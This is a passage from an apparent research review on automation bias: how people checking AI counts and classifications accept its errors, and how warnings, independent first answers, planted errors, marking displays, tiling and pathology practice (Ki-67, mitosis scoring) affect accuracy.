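Vicente and Matute also showed people pictures that the AI had never labelled, with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these pictures in the direction of its earlier mistakes, compared with 43% for people who had not yet used it. In the third experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%.

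A labelled picture can change how people turn an impression into a number, but that should not affect their judgement of which colour has more cells. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may instead have learned a different rule from the AI's labels, or needed time to start looking carefully again. Either way, a checker who has worked with a biased AI is a poor choice for an independent second opinion on its reports.

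### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a message before the task could reduce these errors. In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest were told nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the pictures the AI mislabelled.

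| Experiment | Message | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The two percentages in the first experiment give the same information, but only the group told about the errors did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the work with AI. The uninformed students still followed the AI when it was wrong, although they later estimated that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%.

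The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment but had little effect in the third while the AI was on. In the third, warned participants had a 32% error rate with the AI, eight times the rate of people who worked without it.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment reduced the bias people carried over after the AI was switched off. Their evidence is that the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant. The second experiment is better evidence for the benefit of a warning.

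Warnings hardly made checkers reject more correct claims here. On the comparable pictures that the AI had labelled correctly, error rates with and without a warning differed by two percentage points or less. However, Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less. A warning is very easy to add, but a manager should not count on it to protect against wrong claims.

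### Estimating a crowd before and after advice

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments on counts rather than majorities. In total, 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. Each participant saw ten photographs, each with between 15 and 5,000 people. Five were hard, and the other five were easier because each showed an enlarged quarter of a hard one.

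Participants first gave their own estimate. They then saw a number attributed to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and estimated again. The researchers supplied all the numbers themselves and varied only the label. In the first two experiments, the number shown was always correct.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

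weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a checker first estimates 80 seals, sees an AI's count of 100 and settles on 90, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the checker stayed at 80 and 1 if the checker switched to 100.

Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, reports average weights of 0.49, 0.53 and 0.45 for the three experiments. The next table shows the weights for a participant of average accuracy, derived from his regression results.

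| Photographs | Advice labelled as other people's average | Advice labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, experiment 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Hard, experiment 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Easy, experiment 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Hard, experiment 2 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

How much people relied on the advice depended more on the difficulty of the photograph than on the advice's label. They relied more on both kinds of advice when the crowd was large, and the extra weight they gave to the algorithm also grew slightly. This makes sense if the AI is accurate, because people's own estimates are less reliable for large crowds. But AI systems also make more mistakes with large crowds, so checkers may rely most on the AI's least accurate counts.

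If the checker who has to tell 100 seals from 110 gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.63, false acceptances would rise from 37% to 59% and false rejections would fall from 37% to 18%. This is an inference, because Bogert and colleagues asked people for estimates, not to accept or reject a claim.

### Advice that is twice the true number

In the third experiment, half of the advice was correct and the other half was twice the true number. On easy photographs, people gave the algorithm's correct advice about 0.15 more weight than its doubled advice. On hard photographs, they gave both almost the same weight, according to Bogert's regression.

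The same weight can cause a much larger shift when the advice is wrong. Suppose a photograph shows 1,000 people and a participant first estimates 700. With a weight of 0.5, correct advice moves the estimate to 850. Advice of 2,000, twice the true count, moves it to 1,350, so an estimate that was 30% too low becomes 35% too high.

This result casts doubt on whether the formula for checking counts works for large crowds. The formula predicts that a checker with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would almost never mistake 1,000 people for 2,000. But it assumes that the checker knows what 2,000 people look like. Most people don't, so they may find both figures believable even when they could easily see which of two crowds was twice as large.

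When the advice was wrong, people discounted it slightly more if it came from an algorithm than if it came from other people. They relied more on the algorithm than on the crowd overall, and the size of this gap did not clearly depend on their own accuracy. A manager therefore cannot assume that the best estimators will be the most sceptical of an AI.

### Extra work, bonuses and attitudes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether the way checkers work and are paid changes how many errors they find. Their 2,784 participants checked tables from company reports to decide whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The task involved no counting, but participants had to accept or reject a stated number, as someone checking an AI's count does. The researchers prepared the AI's answers, and four of the seven that they scored were wrong.

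Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants, so they accepted more wrong ones and rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject a figure without changing how well they could tell correct figures from wrong ones.

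The effect could be stronger for counts, because recounting 200 seals to replace a wrong count takes minutes, while correcting a figure from a table takes seconds. A manager could let checkers flag a count without replacing it, and have someone else do the recount.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. A larger bonus might work better, but money cannot help people find errors they do not know how to recognise. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about which figures counted. Similarly, a checker who does not know whether a seal survey includes pups cannot reliably judge its count.

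Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptical participants found more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not randomly assign attitudes, so the result does not show that making people more sceptical would improve their accuracy.

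### An experiment in which people used the AI well

People don't always show automation bias. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as dog, truck and oven. Each person worked with one of three real AI models. One model was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Participants saw the AI's answer from the start on three quarters of the images.

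People did better with AI than without it, even with the weakest model. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with a theoretical limit, which counts an image as correct if either the person alone or the AI alone would have got it right. Participants came close to this limit, which would require always knowing whether to believe their own answer or the AI's.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that there was no automation bias. They tested for it by comparing people's accuracy with the accuracy of always choosing the AI's answer. By this definition, someone who follows the AI too often, but not always, would not count as biased. The results close to the theoretical limit are stronger evidence that people relied on the AI appropriately.

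The researchers offer three explanations for the good results: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, participants had to rate their confidence in every answer, and they learned the right answer after each image. Expertise alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the tissue experiments, because participants in those were also very accurate without AI. Feedback is a more promising explanation, because those participants received none after the practice pictures, so they could not learn which labels to distrust.

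People also got different information from the AI in the two experiments. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues showed the model's confidence in each category as a shade of green, so people could see when its confidence was low. The tissue labels looked equally certain whether they were right or wrong. A wrong answer may also be easier to notice when there are 16 categories. Someone who can see a dog is unlikely to accept "oven", but both "positive" and "negative" are plausible for a picture with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells.

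No experiment described here varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback is the hardest of them to provide for quantity claims, because checkers are needed only when nobody yet knows the right answer.

### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the checker has recorded their own. The second tissue experiment suggests how much this could help. People who saw the AI's labels gave the right answer on about 6.5 of the 10 mislabelled pictures. People without AI gave the right answer on about 9.4 of them, and their answers differed from only about 0.2 of the 50 correct labels. Comparing these independent answers with the AI's would therefore have exposed nearly all of its mistakes, with very few false alarms.

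Having checkers answer before they see the AI's claim helps only if their first answer is used. Bogert and colleagues' participants all recorded an estimate before they saw the advice, and still moved their estimates about halfway towards it. If checkers may revise their answer afterwards, the software should keep the original and compare that with the AI's claim.

In the third tissue experiment, working without the AI first did not reduce people's errors once they had it. Half of the participants judged 40 pictures alone before the AI was switched on. Their error rate on the critical pictures then rose from 7% to 37%, the same as for people who had started with the AI.

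When majorities are narrow, people who judge images at a glance without seeing the AI's answer raise many false alarms. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims about beaches with a 55% majority, 50 of them wrong, and a checker with a Weber fraction of 0.15 records an answer for each in this way. The checker would disagree with about 42 of the wrong claims and 162 of the correct ones, so the AI would be wrong in only about one in five disagreements. Independent checking therefore works best if someone then counts the objects in the disputed images.

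Recording an answer first also takes time that the AI was supposed to save. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues accept that an independent first judgement can reduce overreliance, but call the procedure artificial because of this extra time. A compromise is to hide the AI's answer on a random tenth of images. If a checker disagrees with 8% of hidden answers but rejects only 2% of visible ones, the AI's answer is influencing the checker's decisions. The manager can then hide more answers from that checker.

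### Planting known errors

People searching for something, such as a weapon in luggage, tend to miss a larger share of cases when it is rare. People checking a good AI face the same problem, because most of its claims are correct and accepting them becomes a habit. In the tissue experiments, people accepted more of the later wrong labels than of the earlier ones. Vicente and Matute suggest that fatigue, habit and growing trust may all have contributed.

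None of these experiments tested rare errors. At least a sixth of the answers were wrong in the tissue experiments with AI, as were more than half of the scored answers in the work by Beck and colleagues. People may be even less watchful when an AI is wrong only once in a hundred images.

A manager can plant reports known to be wrong so that checkers see errors more often. Signal detection theory predicts the effect. Suppose wrong counts are about 23% too low, so the AI reports 100 seals when there are 130. Suppose also that a checker with a Weber fraction of 0.15 knows how common errors are and chooses the dividing line that produces the fewest mistakes. The calculation treats the noise as 15 seals whether there are 100 seals or 130.

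| Share of reports that are wrong | Rejects if the beach seems to hold more than | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 137 seals | 68% | 1% |
| 20% | 125 seals | 38% | 5% |
| 50% | 115 seals | 16% | 16% |

Planting wrong reports mainly makes the checker more willing to reject a report. If 50 of 1,000 real reports are wrong, the manager would have to plant about 188 more wrong ones to raise their share to 20%. The checker would then accept 19 of the 50 real errors instead of 34, but would reject about 43 correct reports instead of six. Catching 15 more errors would therefore require 188 extra checks and lead to 37 more unnecessary recounts.

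Real checkers may not adjust this well. Beck and colleagues showed half their participants three wrong figures at the start and the other half three correct ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups judged the next seven. In other studies that Vicente and Matute review, seeing an AI fail early made people less willing to follow it, but it can also make them too reluctant to use it. None of these studies tested errors planted throughout a long job, which is what a manager would need.

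Because the manager knows the right answers, planted errors can also be used to estimate each checker's false acceptance rate directly, from the share of planted errors that the checker accepts. This is valuable because people differ so much in how often they follow a wrong AI. The manager can then tell checkers straight away when they have missed a planted error, which restores some of the feedback that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants received.

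The estimate is more accurate the more closely the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. If the AI typically misses a few half-hidden seals, planting reports that are off by half will make checkers seem far better at catching its errors than they are. One way to get realistic errors is to collect images on which the AI has already failed, have several people establish the right count, and show the AI's original wrong reports to checkers who have not seen those images.

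## Experiments on displays that make a count easier to check

A manager can plant errors to find out which checkers miss mistakes, but the display also affects how many mistakes people find. Few experiments have compared displays for counting. In the most relevant one, people counted the objects themselves instead of accepting or rejecting a stated number, so its results are only indirect evidence about checking.

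### Counting with boxes, dots and faulty marks

To find out how marks affect counting, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, had online workers count the animals in 30 aquarium photographs. About 36 people took part in each of seven conditions. The researchers made the marks by altering the ground truth, which had a box around every animal, instead of using an AI's output, so they knew exactly which errors the marks contained.

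In some conditions, the researchers shifted the boxes, removed half of them, or doubled their number by adding false boxes at random places. In others, they replaced each box with a small red dot at its centre. Participants who had seen marks then answered 12 questions about their trust in the system.

| Marks on the photograph | Average error (animals) | Average time | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
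| None | 3.7 | 18.6 s | not measured |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Correct dots | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 57.7 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 s | 63.7 |
| Correct boxes plus as many false ones | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
| Half the boxes removed | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |

Correct boxes cut the average error by more than half, and correct dots halved it again. De Witte and colleagues had expected dots to work better because overlapping boxes can form what looks like an extra box. People counted as accurately with shifted boxes as with correct ones but took about 12 seconds longer per photograph. Shifted dots caused no such delay.

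People's counts were closer to the truth with faulty marks than with no marks. Someone who only counted the boxes would have been off by half the number of animals when half the boxes were missing, and by the number of animals when there were twice as many boxes as animals. The photographs probably held many animals, since people who saw no marks were off by 3.7 on average. The errors of only 2.2 and 2.5 with faulty marks therefore suggest that most participants noticed the faults and partly corrected for them.

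The drop in trust also suggests that people noticed the errors, but errors this large are easy to see. On the seal photograph, they would amount to 100 boxes on bare sand and rock, or 50 seals without a box. If an AI overlooks three half-hidden seals, the mistake is much less obvious. The study did not test whether people notice a few subtle omissions like these, and a checker who sees 97 neat marks might just count them without looking for missed seals.

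### Why a missing mark is harder to find than a false one

Suppose an AI marks 98 of the 100 seals in a photograph and also marks two dark rocks, so it reports 100. A checker can find the rocks by checking whether each mark is on a seal. An overlooked seal has no mark, so it could be anywhere in the photograph, perhaps half hidden behind a marked one. After finding one overlooked seal, the checker still doesn't know whether there is another.

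People find it hard to search a whole image because they lose track of where they have looked. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) note in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people have no clear memory of this, and that checking every item methodically is difficult, if not impossible, in most circumstances. As a result, people often never look at what they are searching for. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* that radiologists did not search the area with the lesion in 24% to 36% of missed cases in mammography.

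Marks may make this worse. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that people search a marked area first and other areas less. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, measured how often people miss what the software has not marked. In her second experiment, 20 students with brief training searched 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained one cancerous mass. A red box surrounded the mass in 60 of those 100, was in the wrong place in 20 and was absent in 20.

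When the boxes appeared with the image, students missed 6% of the correctly boxed masses but 29% of masses overall. They must therefore have missed at least 40% of the masses without a correct box. They did worst when there was no box. However, they only had to say whether the image contained a mass, so someone who mistook a wrongly boxed area for a mass got credit for finding the real one. The true miss rate for images with a wrong box was probably higher.

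Each mammogram contained at most one mass, whereas someone checking an AI's count of seals sees many marked animals and a few unmarked ones. The aquarium photographs with half the boxes removed are more like the seal images, and in those photographs the remaining boxes helped on balance. The two studies suggest that marks improve counts overall but that people miss much of what the AI missed.

A good AI's subtle omissions may be especially hard to catch because they are rare. Kunar describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. According to *The message matters*, the same effect occurs in breast screening.

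A possible remedy is to let people search before the marks appear. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out that this allows radiologists to complete their usual systematic search first. In Kunar's experiment, delaying the marks lowered the share of missed masses from 29% to 21% without significantly increasing false alarms. But the gain came from images with a misplaced box, and the delay made no significant difference for masses without a box. Students also missed more of the correctly boxed masses when the marks were delayed (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

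Making the boxes optional did not work well either. In an earlier experiment, students given the choice viewed the boxes for only 34% of the images, and missed more masses than when the boxes appeared automatically.

### Numbered marks and clicks

The table lists the designs and the evidence for each. "Tested" means people used the design on the kind of task named, and "inferred" means the evidence comes from a related task.

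| Display | Evidence | Mistakes it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Dots instead of boxes | Tested on people counting | Phantoms, duplicates |
| Marks hidden until the checker has searched | Inferred | Phantoms |
| Numbered marks | Untested | Duplicates, a total that differs from the marks |
| Clicking on each object | Inferred | Omissions, phantoms, duplicates |
| Tiles with a few objects each | Tested on people correcting counts, but not against a whole image | Omissions, phantoms, duplicates |
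| Enlarged crowded areas | Inferred | Omissions, duplicates |
| Objects sorted by label | Inferred | Wrong labels, phantoms |
| Objects arranged in pairs | Inferred, with no clear benefit | A wrong majority |
| Answers from several models | Tested on image descriptions, inferred for counts | Mistakes that the models do not share |

If the AI numbered its marks, a checker could compare the highest number with the reported total. This would be useful because some models report a total that differs from the number of marks they made. Numbering would also make it easier to go through the marks in order. It would not reveal an unmarked seal, and an unbroken series from 1 to 97 might even make an incomplete count look complete.

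All of Yue and Vance's workers counted by clicking, so their results do not show how much the clicks or the numbered dots helped. Clicking probably helps people keep their place. Feedback about eye movements seems to be a poor substitute, since *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* found no benefit from it.

Checkers expose the most mistakes when they click on the seals in a photograph without the AI's marks. Software can then match the clicks to the marks. A click without a mark may be a seal the AI missed, and a mark without a click may be a false detection or a seal the checker missed. Suppose the AI misses five of the 100 seals and the checker misses three others. Their totals, 95 and 97, differ by only two, but the matching identifies eight places to check again. If the checker instead clicks on the AI's marks to confirm them, all five of the AI's omissions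 go unnoticed.

It may also help to ask checkers whether the things they clicked on look like the named object. Yue and Vance added such a question after a pilot study in which people counted some generated shapes as the named object even though the shapes did not look like it. A similar question could separate doubts about what the AI counted from doubts about how many there are.

### Dividing the photograph into tiles

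People can check a large count part by part if each part of the image holds few enough objects to subitize, or number at a glance. *Interactive Class-Agnostic Object Counting* (Huang, Ranjan and Hoai, 2023) presents a tool based on this idea for models that estimate the density of objects. The tool divides the image into irregular regions, each with an estimated total close to a whole number and no higher than about four. The user clicks on a region whose estimate looks wrong and selects a range for the true number, and the model adjusts its count of the whole image.

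Eight people used the tool on 20 photographs that the model had counted badly. After about three corrections per photograph, the average error fell from 93 objects to 45. Each correction took about four seconds. Simulated users who picked regions at random reduced the error only to 60 with three corrections, so the real users probably found regions where the count was clearly wrong.

The experiment did not compare the tiles with an undivided image or measure how many wrong regions people missed. Much of the improvement came from the model rather than the person. In simulations on other photographs, correcting only the selected regions left an average error of 20.7 objects, compared with 12.8 when the model also adjusted the rest of its count.

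Tiles of equal size are easier to make than irregular ones, but they contain different numbers of seals. The table is based on the assumptions that the 100 seals are scattered at random and that each tile takes four seconds.

| Number of tiles | Average seals per tile | Tiles with more than four seals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | about 9 | 1 min 40 s |
| 50 | 2 | about 3 | 3 min 20 s |
| 100 | 1 | fewer than 1 | 6 min 40 s |

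Real seals crowd together, so more tiles would be too full. If software instead drew the borders around groups of four seals, 25 tiles would be enough. Even then, checking the tiles would take about as long as clicking on every seal, if each click took one second.

Showing the AI's count for each tile of a photograph makes a small error easier to see. If the AI overlooks one of 100 seals on a beach and reports 99, a checker with a Weber fraction (w) of 0.15 who glances at the whole beach would judge the count correctly about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the tile with the overlooked seal, the AI's count is three and the checker can see four. A checker who misjudges one tile in 100 would catch this error 99% of the time. If the AI's counts were all correct, the same checker would wrongly question at least one of the 25 tiles about 22% of the time, but a second look at a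 tile takes only a few seconds.

This example assumes the overlooked seal is in plain view. AI systems tend to overlook objects that are hard to see, and a checker may miss those too, even in a small tile.

Seals that cross the border between tiles need a counting rule. Jia and colleagues told models to count only objects whose centres were inside the tile, and warned them that a tile might be empty. A checker could follow the same rule if the display showed a strip of the picture around the tile, since the centre of a cut-off seal is otherwise hard to locate. Huang and colleagues asked for a range instead of an exact number partly because their regions could contain parts of objects.

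The way tiles appear on the screen may also matter. Diaz and colleagues had students look for a cartoon character in crowded drawings for 2.4 seconds. Some drawings appeared whole and others as 16 segments, one after another in the middle of the screen. When the character was present, students found it in 50% of whole drawings and 65% of segmented ones, but false alarms also rose from 10% to 17%. In a later experiment, the hit rate was 68% for whole drawings, 78% for segments shown in the middle of the screen, and 51% when each segment appeared in its own position, probably because students lost time moving their eyes to each new segment.

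A checker with no time limit may gain less from seeing one tile at a time, but showing the tiles in sequence would still prevent the checker from skipping part of the beach.

Tiles with four objects are impractical for very large crowds. A photograph of 5,000 people would need at least 1,250 tiles, which would take almost an hour and a half to check at four seconds each. For crowds, Huang and colleagues allowed up to 50 people per region and asked for counts in ranges of ten. However, they tested this only with simulated users, and real people cannot recognise such numbers at a glance.

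### Enlarging crowded areas

In the crowd experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people relied less on the advice when they saw an enlarged quarter of a photograph than when they saw all of it. This is only indirect evidence for enlargement. The enlarged pictures also contained fewer people, so enlargement may not explain the difference.

Workers in the studies by Yue and Vance could zoom in up to three times, but the researchers did not compare them with people who could not zoom. Enlarging an image should help when seals are small but distinct, though a checker who zooms in has to keep track of which parts of the beach they have already checked. Combining enlargement with tiles would solve that problem.

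### Sorting objects by label when the AI claims a majority

For a majority claim, software can sort cut-outs of the marked seals into columns by the AI's labels. Arranging yellow and blue dots in separate columns helped people judge which colour was in the majority, but arranging them in pairs did not. The columns also make it easy to look for a dark seal among those labelled pale.

A checker could overturn a wrong majority by finding only some of the wrong labels. Suppose the AI labels six of the 55 dark seals as pale and reports 51 pale and 49 dark. Moving two of the six back to the dark column would restore the dark majority. If the checker had a 50% chance of noticing each wrong label, independently of the others, they would find at least two of them 89% of the time. This calculation is an inference, and nobody in the experiments described here used such a display to check an AI.

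Sorted cut-outs can also show that the AI counted the wrong kind of object. *ABC Easy as 123* (2023), which presents a model that counts several kinds of objects at once, notes that users may not know which number belongs to which kind. It proposes showing them a few cropped examples of what the model counted. Examples chosen by software could confirm that the AI counted seals and not rocks, but could easily leave out the occasional rock it counted by mistake. Neither a few examples nor a full set of cut-outs would show the seals the AI missed.

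### Comparing answers from several models

Blind people often use AI descriptions of images that they cannot check by looking. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an AI application for two weeks. It answered 22% of their requests incorrectly and declined to answer another 11%, but participants still gave it an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5.

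*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research on ImageExplorer, a tool that lets blind people explore an image by touch, layer by layer. Blind participants became more sceptical of the AI's errors when they used the tool than when they read captions.

Users can also take disagreement between models as a warning. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. For each image, participants got one description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed.

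| | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct reports of false or unverifiable claims | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Mistaken reports | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

People made more mistaken reports when they could compare descriptions, but a smaller share of their reports were mistaken. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 22% of reports were mistaken with one description and about 13% with the summary. The increase in correct reports overstates the benefit of comparing, because nine descriptions contain more false claims to find than one does.

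Participants judged some numbers by how much they varied between models, although the study did not focus on counts. One participant accepted small differences but distrusted a figure on a map because it varied too much. A sighted checker could use such variation to decide which photographs to count. For example, if three models report 98, 100 and 131 seals in the same photograph, at least one of them is badly wrong.

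Agreement between models is weaker evidence. When Chen and colleagues' participants had several descriptions, they relied on inconsistency for about 95% of their reports, so they had little chance of catching an error that all the models made. Since models tend to report too few objects in crowded pictures, three similar counts of a packed beach may all be too low.

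## Studies of checking in pathology, wildlife surveys and crowd counts

Some of the diagnoses pathologists make depend on a count or proportion of cells in a tissue sample. Several studies have measured how pathologists' answers change when they see an AI's figure. These studies are more direct evidence about checking than the experiments with dots, because they used trained pathologists and real AI systems. But the pathologists gave their own figures instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. There is less evidence about wildlife surveys and crowd counts.

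### Estimating the share of stained cells

Ki-67 is a protein that marks growing cells. Laboratories stain breast tumours for it, and a higher percentage of stained tumour cells suggests a more aggressive cancer. In *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments*, Dy, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 90 pathologists estimate this percentage in ten small tissue samples, once with AI and once without. The samples had an average of 2,093 tumour cells, and 7% to 28% of the cells were stained. For the ground truth, a trainee pathologist marked the cells by hand and a specialist verified the marks. The AI marked each tumour cell as stained or unstained and displayed the percentage.

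The pathologists' average error was 5.9 percentage points without AI and 2.1 with it. The AI's own average error was 1.5 points, so the pathologists would have been slightly more accurate if they had copied its figures. On nine of the ten samples, their average error with AI was larger than the AI's.

The pathologists could see all the marks but cannot have checked many of them. They were told to count 500 cells, but the median time per answer was 6.4 seconds with AI and 7.5 seconds without it. The study therefore mostly compares quick estimates made with and without AI, and does not show how either compares with a careful count.

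The AI made its largest error on a sample in which 27.8% of the cells were stained, reporting 33.9%. The pathologists' average estimate was 19.6% without AI and 32.3% with it, so they moved about nine tenths of the way to the AI's figure. In the crowd experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people moved only about half of the way towards the advice. The AI's wrong figure still helped the pathologists, reducing their average error from 8.5 points to 5.6, very slightly below the AI's own error of 6.1.

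Dy and colleagues excluded 26 of the 116 people who finished the study because at least one of their answers was off by more than 20 points. The trends were similar with these people included. Only 14% of the participants were practising pathologists, and many were retired.

Earlier studies that Dy and colleagues cite also found large gains. In one, 30 pathologists assessed 100 slides through a microscope with built-in AI, and their average error fell from 9.6 to 4.5 points. They took 24 seconds with the AI instead of 12, so they may have spent some of that time examining its marks.

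### When a treatment depends on the percentage

Regulators in the United States and Canada approved the drug abemaciclib for certain high-risk patients with a Ki-67 share of at least 20%. A small error in the percentage can therefore change a patient's treatment. The pathologist's task resembles checking a majority claim, but with the dividing line at 20% instead of 50%.

The table shows how the pathologists in the study by Dy and colleagues did on the four samples with the highest shares.

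| True share | AI's figure | Average without AI | Average with AI | Wrong side of 20%, without AI | Wrong side of 20%, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8% | 17.8% | 28.6% | 18.0% | 89% | 13% |
| 23.7% | 22.0% | 17.3% | 22.0% | 77% | 3% |
| 27.8% | 33.9% | 19.6% | 32.3% | 43% | 2% |
| 28.2% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 30.3% | 68% | 0% |

Without AI, most pathologists put three of these four samples on the wrong side of the cutoff, but few did with AI. However, the AI put all ten samples in the study on the right side, so the results do not show whether pathologists would notice if it put one on the wrong side.

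The sample with the AI's largest error suggests that many would not. In 2021, an international working group recommended using Ki-67 to help decide on chemotherapy for certain tumours only if the share is below 5% or above 30%. The sample's true share was 27.8%, and the pathologists' average was below 30% without AI but above it with AI. Under a 30% cutoff, the AI advice that reduced their error would have led many of them to the wrong decision.

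Near a cutoff, even the ground truth may be too uncertain to show which answers are correct. In a sample with 2,093 tumour cells, a share of 19.8% is four or five stained cells short of 20%. If the specialist had judged a few faintly stained cells differently, the answers counted as wrong for that sample would have been counted as correct.

The Canadian Association of Pathologists recommends assessment by a second pathologist or a computer for shares between 5% and 30%. When a laboratory uses AI for this, the two opinions are independent only if the pathologist records an estimate before seeing the AI's.

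### Counting dividing cells

A mitosis is a dividing cell. To grade a breast tumour, pathologists look for the area with the most mitoses, count them there and convert the count into a score from 1 to 3. Two pathologists who both count correctly can therefore still disagree because they chose different areas.

In *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* (Simmat, Guichard and colleagues, 2025), two junior pathologists scored 50 slides with and without AI, several weeks apart. The AI marked individual mitoses and suggested areas to count. The reference was the consensus of three experts who had counted by hand and at first disagreed on 17 of the slides.

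With AI, the share of correct scores rose from 62% to 76% for one pathologist and from 64% to 78% for the other. These are averages, and the results differed widely between scores.

| Score according to the experts | Slides | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | 6% | 33% |
| 3 | 12 | 29% | 67% |

All the improvement came from the slides with more mitoses. But even with AI, the pathologists gave the wrong score to two thirds of the slides that the experts had scored 2, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 77%.

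The AI did poorly in an earlier test on other slides. It found 44% of the mitoses that experts had marked, and 28% of its marks matched one of the experts'. Simmat and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to unreliable expert labels, since mitoses are easy to confuse with dying cells.

An AI this inaccurate can still help if it leads people to the right part of the slide. If it misses mitoses evenly across a tumour, the area with the most marks still has the most mitoses. The two pathologists chose overlapping areas on 44% of slides without AI and 60% with it. With AI, one pathologist's area overlapped with one of its suggestions on 80% of slides, and the other's did on 90%.

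Some evidence also suggests that the pathologists did not follow the AI blindly. One changed the score on eight slides and got seven more right, so none of the changes can have made a correct score wrong. The other changed ten scores and also got seven more right, so at most one change can have made a correct score wrong. These pathologists may have used a much less accurate AI so well because a person can inspect a few dozen marked mitoses one by one, but not 2,000 coloured cells. No study described here compared the two tasks directly.

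The study had only two readers, both from one hospital, and some of the researchers work for Primaa, the company that makes the tool. But the experts' scores did not depend on the AI, so the pathologists' answers moved closer to an independent reference.

### Better agreement without better accuracy

Many studies of AI in pathology measure whether readers agree with one another instead of whether they are right. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists and three medical students with two hours of pathology training assess 50 breast cancer cases without AI, and again four weeks later with it. The AI coloured the stained and unstained cells and displayed the percentage of each.

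Without AI, the pathologists agreed on whether the Ki-67 share was above 15% in 79% of cases. With AI, they agreed in 100%. Agreement among the students rose from 50% to 94%. The students with AI agreed more often than the pathologists without it, but they were not necessarily more accurate.

Solass and colleagues compared the AI's classifications with the original hospital reports, each signed by two pathologists, and found that 11 of the 50 differed for Ki-67. They did not establish the right answer for each case, so the study does not show whether the AI or the report was wrong in those 11. There was no case in which all five readers disagreed with the AI.

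The researchers acknowledge that the readers may have anchored on the AI's figures, a form of automation bias. All the readers worked without AI first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Some of the researchers work for Indica Labs, which makes the software.

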